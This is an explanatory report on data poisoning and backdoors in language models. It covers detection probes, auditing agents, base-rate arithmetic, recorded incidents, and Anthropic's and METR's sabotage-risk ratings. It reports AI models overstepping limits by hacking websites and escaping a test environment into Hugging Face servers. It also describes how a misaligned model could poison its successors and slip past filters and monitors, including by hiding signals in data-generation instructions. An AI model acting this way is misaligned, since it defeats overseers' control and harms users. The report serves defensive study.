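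The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first, the top ten places scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model and 0.34 for a sleeper agent that another team had made, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. The ranking can therefore give an investigator a starting point, but it depends on having prompts near the trigger. The researchers had specified a few such groups themselves, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

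### Probes on internal activity

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a property off a model's internal state. To build one, a tester records the state h at one layer for two sets of texts, those with the property and those without, and subtracts the averages:

- d = average h with the property − average h without it
- score of a new input = h · d

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) applied this to the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The team built the probes without using the trigger or any example of the planted behaviour. They paired general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two. The probe then had to predict from a coding request alone whether the model would write insecure code.

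The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored above 0.99. One of them, built from a single question about whether the model was a helpful AI, scored 0.993. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

The task might have been easy because the trigger changed the models' internal activity so much that even an arbitrary direction sometimes picked it up. In the controls, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic warned that this large change might be a result of how the team had inserted the backdoors.

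Probes did much worse in later tests on other people's backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probes in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* and tested them on backdoors that included jailbreaks, refusals and false sentiment labels. Across six models from three families, two versions of the probe had average scores between 0.40 and 0.74. This test was harder because they built probes on one backdoor and tested them on others, whereas Anthropic had built and tested each probe on the same model. A company that doesn't know which backdoor it faces might need a probe that transfers in this way.

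Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features changed in several backdoors. A classifier that used ten features from one backdoor scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on the rest, and it beat both versions of the probe on five of the six models. The shared features had less influence on a backdoor planted by editing weights.

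*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, gives a higher average for probes on language models, with a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, but cautions that a probe may only be detecting that the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that sparse features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that switched language, but that some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch.

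A probe can also miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model that another team had trained to switch from English to French after a Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. Searching for unusual components may not work either, since *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger in models from the same family used components that normally represent the output language.

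The main limitation for the support company is that a probe reacts to triggered inputs, and the company doesn't have any before release. Probes are therefore more useful as alarms on live traffic, where an attacker eventually has to present the trigger.

### Auditing agents and blind exercises

An auditing agent is a language model with tools for investigating another model. Egler and colleagues' agent could read the fine-tuning dataset, question both the tuned model and the original, run a set of 330 harmful requests, and rewrite those requests in forms that might trigger an attack. For example, it could learn a cipher from a few examples and use it to ask both models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the poisoned model answered the question.

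| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| The standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The dataset, questions and rewritten requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

An agent that could only question the model was almost useless, because it had no basis for choosing its questions. With access to the dataset, it had something to test. This is a problem for a company that downloads a finished model, since the publisher rarely supplies the poisoned data.

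The last row also shows that detection with all tools would drop from 56.2% to 6.2% if the company tolerated no false alarms instead of one in 100 audits. More tools also made the agent better at finding weaknesses in benign models, and Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor can eventually jailbreak a benign model.

When a second agent reviewed ten separate runs of the audit and gave its own verdict, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single run with the same tools. The agent detected all eight kinds of attack at least some of the time, but did worst on subliminal learning, where the data contains only numbers.

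In a related test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and to conceal that objective. They then gave it to four human teams who didn't know what they were looking for. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included questioning the model, searching the data and examining sparse features. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and did not find the objective.

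This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than checking an unknown downloaded model. The teams knew that something was hidden in the model, and its objective influenced many ordinary replies. Investigators have far fewer chances to notice a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Their results concern classifiers, and the two main ones make different assumptions about the tester.

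In the first, the tester can run the model on any input but can't look inside. The attacker starts with a clean classifier f and adds a part that checks for a digital signature hidden in the input:

- g(x) = the attacker's choice, if x contains a valid signature
- g(x) = f(x), otherwise

The attacker, who has the private key, can add a valid signature to any input by changing it slightly. A tester can't forge a signature in a feasible amount of time, so they can't find an input on which g and f differ. The proof assumes only, as is standard, that secure digital signatures exist. A tester who has the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

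The second result covers a tester who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple model called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains the output layer in the normal way. To tell these numbers from properly random ones, a tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The team proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

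No scanner can certify every possible model as clean, so a vendor who says that a scan proves a model safe is claiming too much. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that detectors can be compared only on a given class of backdoors.

The theorem has little bearing on poisoned tickets, because its attacker constructs the model or chooses its random numbers, which a customer or labeller can't do. It doesn't show that ordinary training on poisoned text produces an undetectable backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such training often leaves traces. The second result also doesn't cover language models, in which training adjusts all the layers. The theorem is still a reason to care about who made a model, because inspection may never rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled and malicious publisher.

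### When most alarms are false

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a hosting site has 100,000 models, of which ten are poisoned, and its scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

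- chance that a flagged model is poisoned = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be real, the site would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models, but showing with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is that low would require testing it on about 33,000 without a false alarm.

A second scanner with the same rates would cut the flagged models to about eight poisoned and ten clean ones if the two scanners' errors were independent. They might not be, since both could flag the same unusual but harmless model. The 90% detection rate is also optimistic, because publishers can run a public scanner on their own models and upload only a version that passes.

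The support company checks one model at a time, so its estimate, before scanning, of how likely the model is to be poisoned matters more than the size of the site. If an official release has a one in 10,000 chance of being poisoned, an alarm from this scanner raises that chance to only 0.9%. If a stranger's modified copy has a 5% chance, an alarm raises it to 83%. Both starting figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well.

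False alarms also take less work to rule out when the scanner returns something a person can check. If it reports a candidate trigger phrase, the company can add it to a few dozen tickets and see within minutes whether the replies change. With only a risk score, the company has nothing to test, and a specialist team would need months to investigate 1,000 such alarms.

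## Recorded cases and published likelihood ratings

A scanner's alarm is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how common poisoned models are. Estimates can come from the record of past attacks or from the judgement of risk assessors. The record includes several attacks on training data, but hardly any on the fine-tuning or retraining of language models. The most detailed published likelihood ratings concern an unusual attacker, an AI model that poisons the training data of its own successors.

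### What attackers have corrupted so far

| Case | What the attack reached | Attacker | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A chatbot that learned from its users | Twitter users | Abusive posts, after which Microsoft withdrew it |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | User reports that help train the spam filter | Spammers | Large attempts, with little public detail on damage |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | A shared collection of malware samples | Unknown | None confirmed |
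| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Nothing, since this was a demonstration | Researchers | None |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training runs in a research project | An intern | Disrupted research |
| Pravda network, reported in 2025 | Web pages that crawlers and search tools read | Pro-Russian websites | Chatbots repeat some of its claims, perhaps through search |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Web pages meant for AI crawlers | Activists | None confirmed |

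Tay is the most famous of these cases, but poisoning caused only some of its offensive posts. Some of the worst came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, which required no learning.

The Gmail case is the clearest malicious attempt to corrupt retraining. Gmail's spam filter learns from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. In 2018, Google's Elie Bursztein wrote that spammers had run at least four large campaigns within a few months, reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. A dishonest customer of the support company would use the same route by giving good ratings to bad replies.

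Researchers from McAfee noticed a surge of samples from one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a site where security companies share malware. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of the same program. Some no longer ran, but scanners still labelled them as ransomware, so a detector trained on them could learn to flag harmless files. The research organisation MITRE lists this as a poisoning incident in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. Nobody has established who did it or whether it changed any detector.

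ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said the sabotage had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. The case shows that an insider may have both the access and the wish to sabotage training. However, the public accounts describe disrupted work and don't show that a model with a hidden behaviour ever reached users.

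The attack costs in the section on checking data come from work on Wikipedia and LAION, a public dataset of image links. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how much of such datasets an attacker could change, but they did not poison any themselves.

The Pravda network publishes very many pro-Russian articles, apparently intended more for machines than for human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found such claims in only 5% of answers. They concluded that the chatbots mostly found Pravda pages through web search when better sources didn't cover a subject. If so, the effect is closer to retrieval poisoning, and the models' weights may be unaffected.

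Poison Fountain began in January 2026. It asks website owners to serve faulty material, including code with subtle errors, to the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Its intent to poison models is public, but no developer has confirmed that any of the material affected a model.

None of these is a confirmed case of someone planting a hidden behaviour in a language model during fine-tuning or retraining, and no such case seems to be on the public record. Semgrep's July 2026 statement about widely used open models is consistent with this. The many successful attacks described in earlier sections were laboratory demonstrations.

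Unwanted data gets into training by accident, even at a leading developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. According to a review written by an Anthropic model and printed with the report, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in. Nobody had attacked the company, but an attacker's examples might have got through the same gaps.

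The August report also shows how many people can work close to a developer's training data. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms in the eleven months to April 2026. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got hired. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models for purposes outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, they took no weights or customer data. This is a confirmed case of labelling workers abusing their access, though it wasn't poisoning either.

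### Practitioners report many more cases

Survey results differ greatly from the public record. In 2025 the compliance company IO surveyed about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US, and 26% said their organisation had suffered a data poisoning attack in the past year.

The 26% figure is not a reliable measure of successful attacks, because respondents may have counted blocked attempts, tampered documents in a retrieval system, or bad data that they assumed was malicious. Its accuracy also depends on how well respondents investigated what happened. IO sells products that help companies manage security risks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

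The answers still suggest that the public record is incomplete. If 780 of the 3,000 managers reported an attack and only one in a hundred of them was right, this sample alone would include about eight real cases, none of which is publicly identifiable.

A study published in 2020 suggests why companies might miss attacks. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, which named poisoning more often than any other attack on machine learning as the one that would hurt them most. But 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. A company without those tools is unlikely to discover that someone has poisoned its model.

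### What silence proves

Having no confirmed cases limits how common poisoning can be, but the limit depends on how many cases would have come to light. Suppose that n models each have the same independent chance p of being poisoned, and that every case becomes public. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

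- (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. With no cases among 1,000 models, the upper bound is 0.3%, or three models.

If only a share d of cases would become public, each model produces a public case with probability dp, so the bound becomes:

- (1 − dp)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/(nd)

With n = 1,000 and d = 0.1, the bound is 3%, so a clean record is compatible with up to about 30 poisoned models. As a check, if 30 models were poisoned and each had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that none was discovered would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

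| Share of cases that become public | Upper bound with no cases in 1,000 models |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% or less | 100%, so silence proves nothing |

These are upper bounds, so the second row does not mean that 3% of models are poisoned. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

The value of d is the chance that the owner notices the attack multiplied by the chance that the owner makes it public. If each is 30%, d is 9%. Companies seldom have much to gain from announcing that their model was corrupted, and the chance of noticing varies widely between attacks. Everyone could see that Tay had gone wrong, but only the attacker may ever see a backdoor with a rare trigger at work. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, says that the company expects backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult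 to catch" and that it can't definitively rule out data poisoning or other deliberate sabotage of its training.

Other incidents show that a well-resourced developer can overlook serious problems for a long time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 edition, the commentator thezvi describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. These incidents left records that anyone at the company could have searched, whereas a dormant backdoor leaves no such records until someone triggers it.

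The calculation also assumes that the models are alike, but attackers choose their targets. A thousand hobby projects that nobody attacked are weak evidence of the risk to a bank's payment agent. The count, n, should include only models that a similar attacker would have had a similar reason to attack, so it is much smaller than the number of models in the world.

If n counts training runs, the bound applies to a single run, and a company that retrains monthly takes that risk twelve times a year. If the runs are independent, a bound of 0.3% per run allows a yearly risk of up to 3.5%, and a bound of 3% per run allows up to 31%.

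Assessors do use the absence of major incidents as evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against faults that appear in ordinary use, but weak evidence against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

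### When the attacker is the model itself

Anthropic's risk reports list several ways in which its own models could contribute to a catastrophe. The rating for one of these pathways, "Poisoning the training data of future models", covers poisoning by Claude, not by outside attackers. Anthropic excluded threats "where intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role" from its first such report, a pilot published in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and from the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6.

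The scenario arises because Anthropic uses Claude to write and edit training data. A misaligned Claude, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could add examples that give its successor a goal of Claude's choosing that appears only in certain predictable situations. It would have to add enough poisoned examples to change the successor's behaviour, while keeping each one subtle and not producing so much suspicious material that someone investigated.

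In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February edition that covers all its models, the company says that this pathway requires misaligned actions of "moderate frequency" and "moderate complexity". These terms describe the work the model would have to do. They aren't a forecast of how often poisoning will happen. Anthropic doesn't attach a likelihood to the pathway, and instead rates how strongly each of three factors reduces the risk:

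| Report | Model | Lack of motive | Data review and monitoring | Better safeguards in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

"Strong" means that the factor gives strong reassurance, so the last row is the most worrying.

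Anthropic infers a lack of motive from its tests, which found essentially no sign that the models wanted to make a successor both misaligned and deceptive. The company also argues that one odd episode wouldn't be enough, because the attack needs more data than a model can produce in a single transcript. One episode could be enough if the model also tampered with something widely used, such as the standing instructions of an internal tool.

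Anthropic runs automatic filters over much but not all of its training data, and staff regularly check samples by hand. It expects to catch most attempts to put extremely harmful examples into fine-tuning data, or large amounts of suspicious data into any stage of training. It says these checks aren't enough to rule out the attack.

The third factor is that any poisoning by a current model would have to evade future checks. Anthropic expects progress in comparing models with one another and in tracing behaviour back to training data, but it considers this only weak reassurance.

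The April ratings were lower partly because Mythos Preview was more capable, including at some kinds of covert action, so the tests of its motives were less convincing. Anthropic also gave two reasons to trust data review less. It filters the data for training its monitors less strictly than other data, and a model could get past the filters by altering a small fraction of a dataset after they had run. Anthropic thought its monitoring of the models' activity was more likely to catch such an attack.

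In the April report, Anthropic says it is much easier to create poison that makes a successor behave a certain way only in some contexts than poison that gives it a consistent hidden goal. The hard parts are writing the code that inserts the poison without alerting a monitor, and choosing a trigger that comes up in use but never in safety tests. Anthropic suggests that the model could get round the first problem by hiding a signal in the instructions for generating data, then recognising it when carrying them out. It thinks Mythos Preview might be unable to do this without revealing the plan in its written reasoning.

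Anthropic also leaves out what it calls natural poisoning, where a successor picks up a bad trait by training on an earlier model's ordinary output. Its reason is that the earlier model hasn't taken any misaligned action.

In October 2025, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models, across all pathways, as "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, it rated the same risk as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic wrote in the 2025 report that it didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability, so "very low" can't be read as a specific figure such as one in 10,000.

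### What METR made of the ratings

METR reviewed both sabotage reports with access to unpublished material. For each claim, it graded how far it agreed and, separately, the quality of the supporting reasoning and information.

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the poisoning pathway added little to the expected catastrophic risk from Opus 4. But it found a significant information gap because Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the attack's complexity. The difficulty of poisoning training data depends on a company's precautions, and METR thought models of the time might conceivably manage it at a company that took none. The rating therefore may not apply to a business with weaker controls than Anthropic's.

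In March 2026, METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the same pathway for Opus 4.6, and found significant issues with its reasoning. The assessment relied heavily on tests of the model's motives, which METR didn't think were sensitive enough. Models may recognise an artificial test and behave better in it. METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected there was more.

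An earlier version of that review also questioned Anthropic's argument that extremely subtle poison, spread through a large quantity of data, would "struggle to compete" with ordinary training on clean data. METR wrote that Anthropic hadn't explained its reasoning and that the claim wasn't obviously true. It classed the objection as minor and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report. Even if the argument is right about faint, general influences, it doesn't apply to conventional backdoors, where Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference.

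METR's reviews are the best outside check on these ratings, but Anthropic chose what to share and, in 2026, could veto publication. METR says the only resulting change was to the wording of one minor issue, and that none of its main conclusions depended on it. It hopes to limit Anthropic to redactions in future. The reviews also have the same scope as the reports, so METR's agreement doesn't cover the risk from a dishonest labeller or a hostile government.

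### The nearest rating for human attackers

Anthropic's August 2026 report comes closest to rating poisoning by people. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, as one might shorten the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out its structure. In full, the post is *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*. The report divides the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts:

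- R = R_listed + R_other + R_engineered

R_listed and R_other cover misalignment that arises naturally. R_listed is the risk from the report's eight pathways, which still include the poisoning of future models' training data, and R_other is the risk from anything not on that list. R_engineered is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI model created on purpose. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's definition of "engineered" includes data poisoning.

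Claim 8 in the report is that "risk from engineered misalignment is low". Anthropic argues that the way it trains its models would make it difficult to insert a capable backdoor that escapes detection, and that few people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe. thezvi doubts both reasons but guesses that the rating is right.

The rating applies only to Anthropic's own models and controls, and only to catastrophic harm. A labeller who made a model favour one company's products, or a thief who used a backdoor to steal customer records, could seriously harm the victims without coming near that threshold. The rating also groups people and AI models together, so it doesn't compare an employee with a vendor or a stranger on the internet.

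Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. It cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, though it said its arguments would probably still support "very low". thezvi objects that this is hard to reconcile with Claim 8. None of the three parts can be negative, so if R_engineered alone is low, the total can't be very low. The objection is sound if the terms mean the same thing in both places, but no strict definition separates "very low" from "low". According to The Next Web, the model that reviewed the report said that people inside the company had disagreed about raising the rating.

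In the August report, Anthropic also corrected its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment hadn't considered the human feedback platforms. The correction wasn't about poisoning, but labellers who use such platforms can also corrupt feedback data, so a company that overlooks the platforms in one risk assessment could easily overlook them in another.

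Few published ratings exist apart from Anthropic's. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the Australian-led guidance on data security explain how poisoning works and how to guard against it, but neither rates its likelihood. No public government or industry risk register seems to rate poisoning by outsiders or insiders as "low" or "rare" and give reasons. Companies may well have such entries in their private registers, but the public can't check the reasoning.

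### Why a high rank is not a probability

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models ranks data and model poisoning fourth, after prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and supply chain weaknesses. The Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, also emphasised the threat in an April 2026 memorandum.

These positions don't contradict a low likelihood rating, because they measure something else. Likelihood is the chance that an event happens in a given period, and impact is the damage if it does. Many risk assessments combine the two:

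- expected loss = likelihood × impact

With some invented figures for the support company:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Employee leaks data by mistake | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Poisoned model | 1% | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |

Poisoning ranks last by likelihood but first by expected loss. One assessor could therefore call it unlikely while another puts it at the top of the list, even if both estimate its probability at 1%.

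For the pathways listed in the August report, thezvi explains, Anthropic multiplies the probability that something occurs by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If the probability is 20%, the harm is 100 units and safeguards stop 99% of it, the expected harm is 0.2 units. A probability of 0.2% with no safeguards gives the same result, so a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the event is rare or whether the assessor expects safeguards to contain it.

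A rank carries even less information than a product. It gives the order of the items but not the distances between them, so the fourth item could be almost as likely as the first or a thousand times less likely. A rank also depends on how the list divides up the subject. OWASP's third entry, on the supply chain, includes tampered models and adapters from outside suppliers, which count as model poisoning in the broad sense. If OWASP moved those cases into the fourth entry, poisoning might rank higher without any change in the number of attacks. Training data poisoning was third in the previous edition, but its fall to fourth doesn't show that attacks had become less common.

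Surveys of concern have a similar problem. In a survey by the Irish cyber security centre, seven of the 12 respondents (58%) were somewhat concerned about model poisoning and two (17%) were very concerned. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share of organisations that are at least somewhat concerned could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. A much larger survey would reduce the sampling error, but it would still measure worry rather than how likely poisoning is, and people can reasonably worry about a rare event that would ruin them.

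## The argument that such attacks are unlikely, premise by premise

Few published ratings come with reasons, but the reasons for a low one appear separately in different places. Together they make this argument:

1. Attackers can rarely write to fine-tuning data or weights.
2. An attacker who can write to them has to wait for an uncertain result.
3. Other attacks are cheaper.
4. Controls and tests would stop the attack or expose it.
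5. Few cases have come to light.

Each premise is a reason to lower the estimated likelihood of an attack. If one is weak, the estimate should be higher, perhaps much higher, but the argument as a whole doesn't fail.

### Attackers can rarely write to the data

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this premise. It reviews published attacks on every stage of a language model's lifecycle and finds that most assume the attacker can add or change data, an assumption it calls "often unjustified". The assumption is still standard. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from August 2026, describes data poisoning as "assuming attacker access to the training set".

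He et al. point out that large developers keep their training data private and put it through safety filters, text cleaning and quality checks. A company that tunes a model for its own use usually collects the data itself, and a small dataset is easier to check. Access controls and encryption can protect the stored data.

Anthropic makes a related point about web text. It says the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their material into a training set, not writing enough examples. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

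The weakness in He and colleagues' argument is that keeping data private does not stop outsiders from adding to it. The support company's archive is private, but anyone can add to it by opening a ticket. He and colleagues themselves note that an attacker could take work as an annotator, edit Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot, or send an agent queries that make it store a poisoned record in its memory.

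Attackers can also go through suppliers. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Google warns that data can be poisoned before it reaches the organisation. OWASP also lists model conversion services as a route, since they take in a company's weights and return them in another format.

Ordinary break-ins can also give an attacker write access. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of the data breaches it studied involved a third party, such as a supplier. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers. The incident shows that an intruder can get into a site that many companies depend on, though it isn't evidence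 that anyone has altered a model or dataset there.

Attackers can also publish poisoned data and wait for someone to use it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that outsiders can get poisoned text into web-scale training data at a practical scale. It suggests this may be easier in languages with little text online. Projects with open training data also publish their sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could study.

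However, those findings concern pretraining, and an attacker who publishes poisoned data has little control over who trains on it. According to Fendley and colleagues, Hugging Face hosts over 100,000 public datasets. If a company picked three at random, the chance of including one particular poisoned dataset would be about 0.003%. Companies also tend to choose popular datasets, and a stranger's new upload usually isn't popular.

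Many people can write to some company's training data, but few can write to the data of the particular company they want to attack. This premise is strong for a firm that trains only on documents its own staff wrote, but weak for one that trains on whatever its customers send.

### The result is late and uncertain

An attacker who plants data usually can't see the rest of the training set, choose the settings or run a trial. He et al. argue that attackers lose control once their data enters a multi-stage pipeline. Preference training may overwrite what instruction tuning planted, and a customer's own fine-tuning may dilute it further. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, lists conditions that matter for different poisoning attacks, including access to the labels, how often the model is retrained, and whether the attacker has substitute data to practise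 on.

Average success rates can hide how much attacks vary in reliability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, set up 900 attacks on a small image classifier, each meant to make it give one picture of a plane a particular wrong label. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 79%. Of the 900 attacks, 59% worked in all eight trials and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Pictures that the model classified consistently during training on unpoisoned data were harder to attack.

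Those attackers knew the clean data, the model's design and the training method. Xu and colleagues note that attacks suffer "a severe performance drop" when the attacker has to develop the attack on a substitute model.

An attack that succeeds in a laboratory may also achieve little in practice. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), the Israeli memorandum mentioned in the previous section, gives the example of an attack with a 95% success rate. Such an attack could still fail if the defenders trace it to the attacker, a model update removes it, or it never influences a decision that matters.

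But rehearsal is often easier with language models. Many companies tune open models, and some announce which one, as Cursor did, so an attacker can practise on the same starting weights. Practising on a different model may also be good enough. When Draganov and colleagues used the open model Gemma-3 to write poisoned data, the planted preference also passed to GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public. Xu and colleagues excluded backdoors from their study because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends mainly on the choice of trigger.

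An attacker who rehearses still does so without the victim's clean data and settings. This matters for Draganov and colleagues' attack, which needs poisoned examples to make up a large share of the training set. It matters less for a conventional backdoor, because although the learning rate affects how many poisoned examples are needed, the attacker can plant extra.

The attacker can also test the real model once it is in use. At a support desk, this takes one ticket that contains the trigger. If nothing happens, the attacker can plant more examples before the next monthly run.

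The remaining premise concerns the delay, which the attacker can't shorten. A thief who needs money this month has good reason to choose another method, but an intelligence service preparing for a crisis may not mind waiting. The delay is also shorter if the victim retrains every few hours.

### Other attacks are cheaper

The available evidence on what attackers do mostly supports this premise, though stolen credentials are no longer the most common way in. In Verizon's 2026 data, software flaws were the entry point in 31% of breaches. Misused credentials were the entry point in 13%, according to *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026). Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, according to the National Law Review. These figures cover breaches that someone noticed, so they would tend to miss a well-hidden backdoor.

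Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used Claude for attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals who got into a company typically went straight to its databases to look for customer data. In one case, attackers used a stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic selected notable cases involving its own models, so they aren't a representative sample of attacks, but they show how quickly ordinary methods can succeed.

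Prompt injection also occurs outside the laboratory. Researchers at Google and Forcepoint found instructions for AI agents hidden on real web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages a month. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied how common such pages are and what their creators want. Researchers can count these attacks because the text is on public pages, but they have no comparable way to count backdoors.

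Poison itself costs very little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a price of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million items. The demonstration of a poisoned open model in July 2026 cost less than $100. The bigger differences are in how soon the attacker gets a result and how long the effect lasts:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When the attacker learns the result | What ends it |
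|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A hidden instruction on a page | When an agent reads the page | Deleting the text |
| Stolen credential | A phishing message, or a search for exposed keys | Often within hours | Cancelling the credential and removing the intruder |
| Poisoned public dataset | About $60 in the LAION example | After someone trains on it, perhaps months later | Retraining without the poison |
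| Poisoned open model | Under $100 in the July demonstration | Before release for the behaviour, perhaps never for the victims | Replacing the model |

Suppose a thief wants the support company's customer records. If each phishing message has a 5% chance of working and the thief sends 20 in a month, the chance that at least one works is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the company retrains monthly and a poisoning attempt has a 3% chance of working, the thief gets only one attempt at those odds in the same month, so poisoning would be a poor choice even if it cost nothing.

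Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change what the model says. Stealing customer records would not help a software firm that wants the support model to recommend its payroll add-on. Prompt injection could produce the recommendation in one conversation, but poisoning could produce it in all of them. Activists who want to make models worse have a similar reason to poison the training data.

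States may value an effect that stays hidden. Hershkovitz describes dormant poison, which an attacker plants before a crisis and activates during it. According to the memorandum, employees with a grievance tend to cause obvious damage, while insiders recruited by a state, a rival company or criminals are more likely to plant something subtle that lasts. Changing every password would lock out an intruder but leave a poisoned checkpoint in place.

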